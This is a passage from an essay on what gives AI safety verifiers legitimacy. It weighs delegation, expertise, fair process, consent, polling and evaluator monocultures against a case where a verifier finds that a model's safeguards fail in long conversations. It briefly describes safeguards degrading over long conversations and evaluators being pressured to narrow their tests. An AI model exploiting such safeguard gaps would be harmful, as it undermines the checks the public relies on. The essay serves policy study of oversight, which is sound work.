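- The defiant verifier is competent. It discovers that the model's safeguards fail in long conversations, ministers ask it to keep quiet until after the release, and it publishes at once.
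- The obedient verifier knows what ministers want. It tests only short conversations, passes the model and breaks no rule.

Most people would side with the defiant verifier. A good argument should explain why without also excusing one that is equally defiant but wrong about the model.

### Power on loan from voters

The argument from delegation runs as follows:

1. Voters have the right to decide which risks their society accepts, and they use it by electing officials.
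2. Officials may lend part of that power to somebody else for a defined purpose.
3. The verifier has such a loan, and officials can end it.
4. The verifier therefore acts on the voters' authority.

Most people would justify the authority of a driving examiner or a food inspector in roughly this way. Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, disputes the second premise in *The Privatized State* (2020), arguing that governments cannot hand private organisations the discretion to settle what other people must accept. People have reason to accept an official's ruling because the official acts in everyone's name, within a shared system of public rules. A firm's ruling remains one private party's judgement, even if the firm has a government contract. Closer supervision doesn't solve the problem, because a firm always has to fill gaps in its instructions, and a government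 that left no gaps would be doing the work itself.

A private verifier that decides 300 clean tests are enough, when it could have run 3,000, is filling such a gap. Its defenders can reply that it only reports, that an official decides what follows, and that legislators could set the tolerable number of failures themselves. This reply is good as long as the official really decides, but it is much weaker if officials approve every finding without reading it, or if no insurer will cover a model that the verifier hasn't passed. Cordelli's objection is also a reason to prefer government institutes to private verifiers, although ministers can silence a government institute more easily.

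Whether the verifier that defied ministers had delegated authority depends on the powers the law gave it. If the legislature had required it to publish every finding within ten days, the ministers who asked for silence exceeded their authority. If the law had put the verifier under ministers' direction, it had no delegated right to publish. If it had gone further and blocked the release without a statute allowing it to, it would have lacked delegated authority for that, even though it was right about the safeguards.

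The obedient verifier easily passes this test, which is a serious defect in the argument. Voters judge a government partly on whether it kept them safe, and they need honest findings to do that. The first premise depends on voters being able to control officials, but the obedient verifier helps officials escape that control.

### Knowing better

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. A government has input legitimacy when its choices reflect what citizens want (government *by* the people), and output legitimacy when it solves problems that citizens share and cannot solve alone (government *for* the people). Independent expert bodies such as central banks depend mainly on output legitimacy.

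Applied to AI, the argument starts from nearly everyone's shared interest in avoiding attacks and accidents. Individuals cannot test models themselves, and politicians are tempted to put the next election first. A skilled verifier with no election to win will judge models better than either, so everyone has reason to rely on its findings. Scharpf limits the argument to interests that people share. Preventing an engineered pandemic fits well. The argument fits less well when a verifier decides how many of a hospital's security staff a model may wrongly refuse in order to stop one more attacker, because some people are then denied help to make others safer.

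Good results are also hard to demonstrate. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations are getting less accurate as systems grow more complex. Even a good record may not show that a verifier is competent. Suppose 90 of every 100 models are safe. An obedient verifier that passes everything is right 90 times. A competent verifier that passes 90% of the safe models and fails 90% of the dangerous ones is also right 90 times (81 + 9), but it lets through only one dangerous model instead of all ten. The obedient verifier could claim an excellent record for years, while the government could truthfully complain that the competent one had held up nine safe models.

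A different objection would apply even if the results were good. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, accepts that some people know better than others but denies that this gives them a right to command. A doctor may know what a stranger should eat but has no right to order the stranger to eat it. Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". He argues that power over other people needs a justification that every reasonable person could accept, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

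A verifier's authority is easy to justify when it only reports its findings, because telling a hospital that a model's safeguards fail in long conversations does not require anyone to act. Its authority becomes harder to justify as the law attaches consequences to those findings. Under the immunity provision that California dropped from SB 813, an injured patient would have lost the right to sue because a private expert had certified the model.

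Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, worries about experts even when they give no orders. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she accepts that citizens must often rely on others' judgement, but she objects to "blind deference", in which they have to accept decisions they cannot check or correct. A patient who reads a one-line public statement about a model's safeguards is close to that position. The patient doesn't need to understand the test, though. It may be enough that a rival laboratory, a journalist or an official can examine it on the patient's behalf and make the verifier respond.

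If the finding is correct, the argument from results strongly supports the defiant verifier's decision to publish it. The argument would not support a veto, because the failure of the safeguards does not settle whether the benefit to small businesses is worth the danger. A government could openly decide that it is and defend that choice at the election.

### A fair way to reach an answer

Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, thought that Scharpf's two categories left out everything that happens between citizens' wishes and the results. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), she called this part "throughput" and judged it by whether the process is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. The matching argument for a verifier has four steps:

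1. People who disagree about the right answer can still agree on a fair way to reach one.
2. A process is fair if those running it work in the open, hear the people affected, give reasons and correct their mistakes.
3. The verifier works this way.
4. Even people who dislike a finding therefore have reason to accept it.

Schmidt observed that good results and wide participation can each make up for some weakness in the other. But a corrupt or secretive process damages legitimacy even when the results are good, and an excellent process does not make up for bad results. A verifier therefore needs fair procedures but cannot rely on them alone.

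The second premise is the weak point, because whoever runs a consultation also chooses who takes part and what they may discuss. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) describes AI companies' own experiments, such as Anthropic's recruitment of 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models. The company running such an exercise can still set the agenda and ignore the advice. The obedient verifier could do the same. It could publish a plan to test short conversations, invite comments, and dismiss every comment about long conversations as "outside the scope", and its records would still be in order.

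Cohen and Suzor do not think better consultation can fully solve this. Drawing on the democratic theorists Robert Dahl and Philip Pettit, they argue that people must also be able to contest a decision, which requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and information from independent sources. Patients would struggle to organise because they don't know in advance that a model will be used against their hospital, although a patients' association could act for them. Lafont defends judicial review on similar grounds, since it lets a single citizen demand that a majority justify itself in public. The complaint routes now open to outsiders rarely require anyone to answer.

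Under this argument, the defiant verifier did well if it kept to its published plan, gave the developer the usual chance to correct errors, and treated the ministers' request as it would have treated anyone else's. It did badly if it rushed out a half-finished result because it disliked the government.

The obedient verifier's main failing was secrecy. If ministers had published an order limiting the test to short conversations, the hospital would have known how little the pass meant, and voters would have known whom to blame.

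### Agreement, and who was asked

According to the argument from consent, the parties to a verification scheme cannot complain about its findings because they freely accepted the scheme. Scharpf also sees value in agreement, because parties that can refuse a deal will refuse one that harms them. But they can also benefit by shifting burdens onto people outside the deal.

That describes the current arrangements well. Six companies signed the White House accord, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed terms with their embedded evaluators. These companies have little ground to complain if an evaluator publishes an unwelcome finding within the agreed terms. But the hospital's patients did not sign any agreement, and most of them never used the model.

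Defenders of a scheme could reply that the patients' elected representatives agreed for them, but this brings back the argument from delegation and its problems. They could also reply that patients would agree to the scheme if they understood it. That depends on how well the scheme protects patients, so this reply relies on results. Consent on its own mostly explains why a developer that invited a verifier in should accept its findings.

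The argument from consent is the weakest guide to these two cases. The defiant verifier did not need ministers' agreement because they were not a party to its contract with the developer, and the obedient verifier satisfied everyone who had been in a position to agree.

### Verifiers without an electorate

An international inspectorate has no voters, and neither does a private evaluator that no legislature set up. Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, considered bodies such as the World Trade Organization in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They did not think the consent of member states was enough, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states often have little choice. They also thought it unrealistic to wait for a worldwide democracy. Instead they proposed that such a body can have a right to rule if,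 roughly:

- democratic states continue to consent to it
- it does not persistently violate basic human rights
- it provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide
- its conduct broadly matches its stated aims and procedures
- it is open enough for outsiders to assess and contest its performance and its aims

This standard is lower than the one people apply to their own government, because without an imperfect inspectorate there may be no inspection at all. It still separates the two cases. An inspectorate that passed models to please its largest funders would fail the fourth condition, because it would claim to verify models while doing something else. One that published an accurate finding against a powerful member's wishes could meet all five conditions, as the International Atomic Energy Agency arguably did over Iraq in 2003.

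The conditions also help in judging evaluators such as METR. Their best claim to legitimacy rests on the third condition, because without METR the public would know less about how well Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. That claim will weaken if a body that answers to voters or a court becomes able to do the same work.

### What people told pollsters

Supporters of licensed verifiers often point to high public support. The best-known figures come from Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)*, a 2025 report based on national polling and focus groups.

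| Survey | Who ran it | Who answered | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom, 2025 | Fathom, the sponsor of California's SB 813 | Americans, in national polling | 67% had a positive impression of IVOs, and 70% called them "an important first step" for AI safety governance |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | The university's polling institute, with its computing and business schools | 1,202 US adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 points either way | 86% supported and 9% opposed requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development |
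| Smith, McKenzie and Jones, 2026 | Virginia State University, for a commission of the state's legislature | Practitioners | IVOs are most useful where harm is "severe or hard to reverse" or existing oversight is inadequate |

Fathom has an interest in the result, since it campaigned for the law its polling supports, but Fathom (2024) said that it was funded by philanthropists and took no money from corporations, including AI developers. Kalkar and colleagues cite the 67% and 70% figures without the sample size or the questions. The wording matters a lot because few people had probably heard of IVOs before a pollster described them. Fathom's website describes them as bodies of experts "fully independent from industry", which would be hard for anyone to object to.

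Quinnipiac University, which published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has no comparable stake, and its question included a drawback, which makes the 86% more impressive. But Quinnipiac asked respondents about standards, not about who should write or check them, or whether the checker should need a licence. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many respondents may have wanted anyone other than those leaders to set the rules.

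The practitioners in the third survey knew more about the subject and gave more qualified answers. They rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification, and they rated IVOs combined with other oversight at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harm. Kalkar and colleagues report these results without giving the number of respondents, and two of the researchers run a project at the university centre that produced the survey.

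These polls are reasonable evidence that Americans would accept independent checks on AI companies, which is legitimacy in the sociological sense. But they are not a mandate, which comes from a decision that authorises something specific, makes somebody answerable for it, and can be reversed later by the people who made it. Poll respondents make no such decision, and the pollster chooses the question.

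A majority of voters can also support an idea when no version of it has majority support. Suppose 67 of 100 voters like the idea of IVOs, but 35 of them would support only a compulsory scheme and the other 32 only a voluntary one. A voluntary law like SB 813 would then have 32 supporters, and a compulsory law would have 35. Fathom's *New Poll* recognises the general problem, saying that standard opinion polling "tends to surface easy agreement on abstract principles". An Axios headline about another Fathom survey reported that Americans want guardrails on AI but "resist key trade-offs".

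Even a majority that agreed on the details could overlook some people. Cohen and Suzor point out, following Pettit, that everyone may share an interest, such as freedom from harassment, while only a small group experiences a particular threat to it, so the majority may see no problem. People whom facial recognition often misidentifies are in this position, and they would barely show up in a national poll.

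Elections and votes in legislatures are better sources of a mandate. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, although people choose a candidate for many reasons. Fathom (2026) announced with approval that Virginia legislators had passed a bill on IVOs by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to none in the other. Those votes carried authority, but only for a study.

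### Evaluators who think alike

People who tell pollsters they want independent experts presumably mean experts who are independent of AI companies. But an evaluator that takes no money from these companies can still share their outlook. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that the close ties between evaluators and developers' staff could produce an ideological "monoculture" that weakens scrutiny.

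*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, and finds the same names recurring on boards and staff lists. One METR board member, for example, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, had previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at a philanthropic fund. Bak-Coleman traces much of the field's growth to money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival.

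The overlap also appears in the AI auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which has authors at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four evaluators that OpenAI embedded later the same year. According to the paper, not all of its authors endorse every claim in it. Shared careers do not prove shared opinions either. Hedley, for example, went on to help lead a public campaign against OpenAI's restructuring plan. The field is young, so the people with the necessary skills are bound to know each other.

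Still, shared blind spots could greatly weaken verification. Suppose five verifiers examine the same model and each has a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If half of each verifier's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, that chance rises to about 5%. Adding a sixth verifier with the same blind spot would hardly change the figure, but adding one without it would cut the figure by about 90%.

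Estlund raised a version of this worry about giving extra political power to the educated. A group chosen for its knowledge may share biases that nobody has identified yet, so screening for known biases is not enough. Kalkar and colleagues concede that political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. They want evaluators to state their value choices openly, rather than have no values, and to keep a record connecting each finding to its evidence, so that someone with different values can check the reasoning.

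### Politicians as the remedy

If verifiers held similar views, a legislature could try to change that by requiring them to be ideologically balanced. Someone would then have to classify evaluators by their opinions, and that person would probably work for a politician. A government that disliked a verifier's finding could remove the verifier for lacking balance.

Governments sometimes use respectable reasons as pretexts. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an essay by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, gives the example of Gabon, which cited false information and cyberbullying when it suspended Facebook and TikTok. In the United States, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over the military use of its models. Some commentators saw the label as political retaliation. The essay also criticizes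 companies, noting that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place, because its competitors were pressing ahead.

The risks of a monoculture and of political interference therefore call for different remedies. Licensing officials can bring in a wider range of verifiers without examining anyone's beliefs, by admitting people from medicine, consumer testing or disability groups and paying for their training. They can limit political interference by removing verifiers only for faults in their methods or conduct, and publishing the reasons. A rule about verifiers' opinions would reduce the risk of a monoculture, but it would also give ministers a new way to control findings.

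### Several verifiers instead of one

Just Security recommends several layers of oversight, including independent boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users. Similarly, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on each leading developer to embed several organisations with different viewpoints and leave them free to say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. Bak-Coleman's findings are a reason to look closely at which organisations are chosen, but the request is a good one.

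Having more than one verifier would help answer the question the two cases raised. If a second team repeated the defiant verifier's test and got the same result, the government would find it much harder to call the first team incompetent or biased. If the second team found nothing wrong, the public would have reason to suspect the first team had made a mistake. A second team would also probably expose the obedient verifier, unless the same minister could put pressure on both.

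The most serious drawback of competition between verifiers is that developers can choose the one most likely to pass them. Buyers may also be unable to compare the results. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company and co-wrote the paper by Kalkar and colleagues, says that in every engagement she helps clients define what counts as "good". Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says clients can't really tell which evaluators are legitimate, and that numbers are hard to compare across firms if each invents its own tests. Both would benefit from a better organised market, but they are also describing a weakness in their own work.

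The legal scholar Julia Black argues in *Constructing and Contesting Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Regulatory Regimes* (2008) that when many bodies share regulation and none is in overall charge, each needs acceptance from several audiences. Some audiences care about legality, others about democratic control, fairness or performance, and a body may lose one audience's trust by satisfying another. METR faces this problem when it decides whether to accept redactions. If it refuses them, Anthropic may end its access, and if it accepts too many, outside researchers may stop believing its reports.

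Having several verifiers is more useful when they compete on the quality of their methods than when they compete for clients. A common minimum test would let buyers compare results, and each verifier could add its own tests to look for problems the others had missed. Someone would also have to be responsible for resolving disagreements. If one verifier passes a model's safeguards and another reports that they fail in long conversations, a hospital considering the model cannot tell which is right. An official with a duty to order a third test could find out before the model is released.
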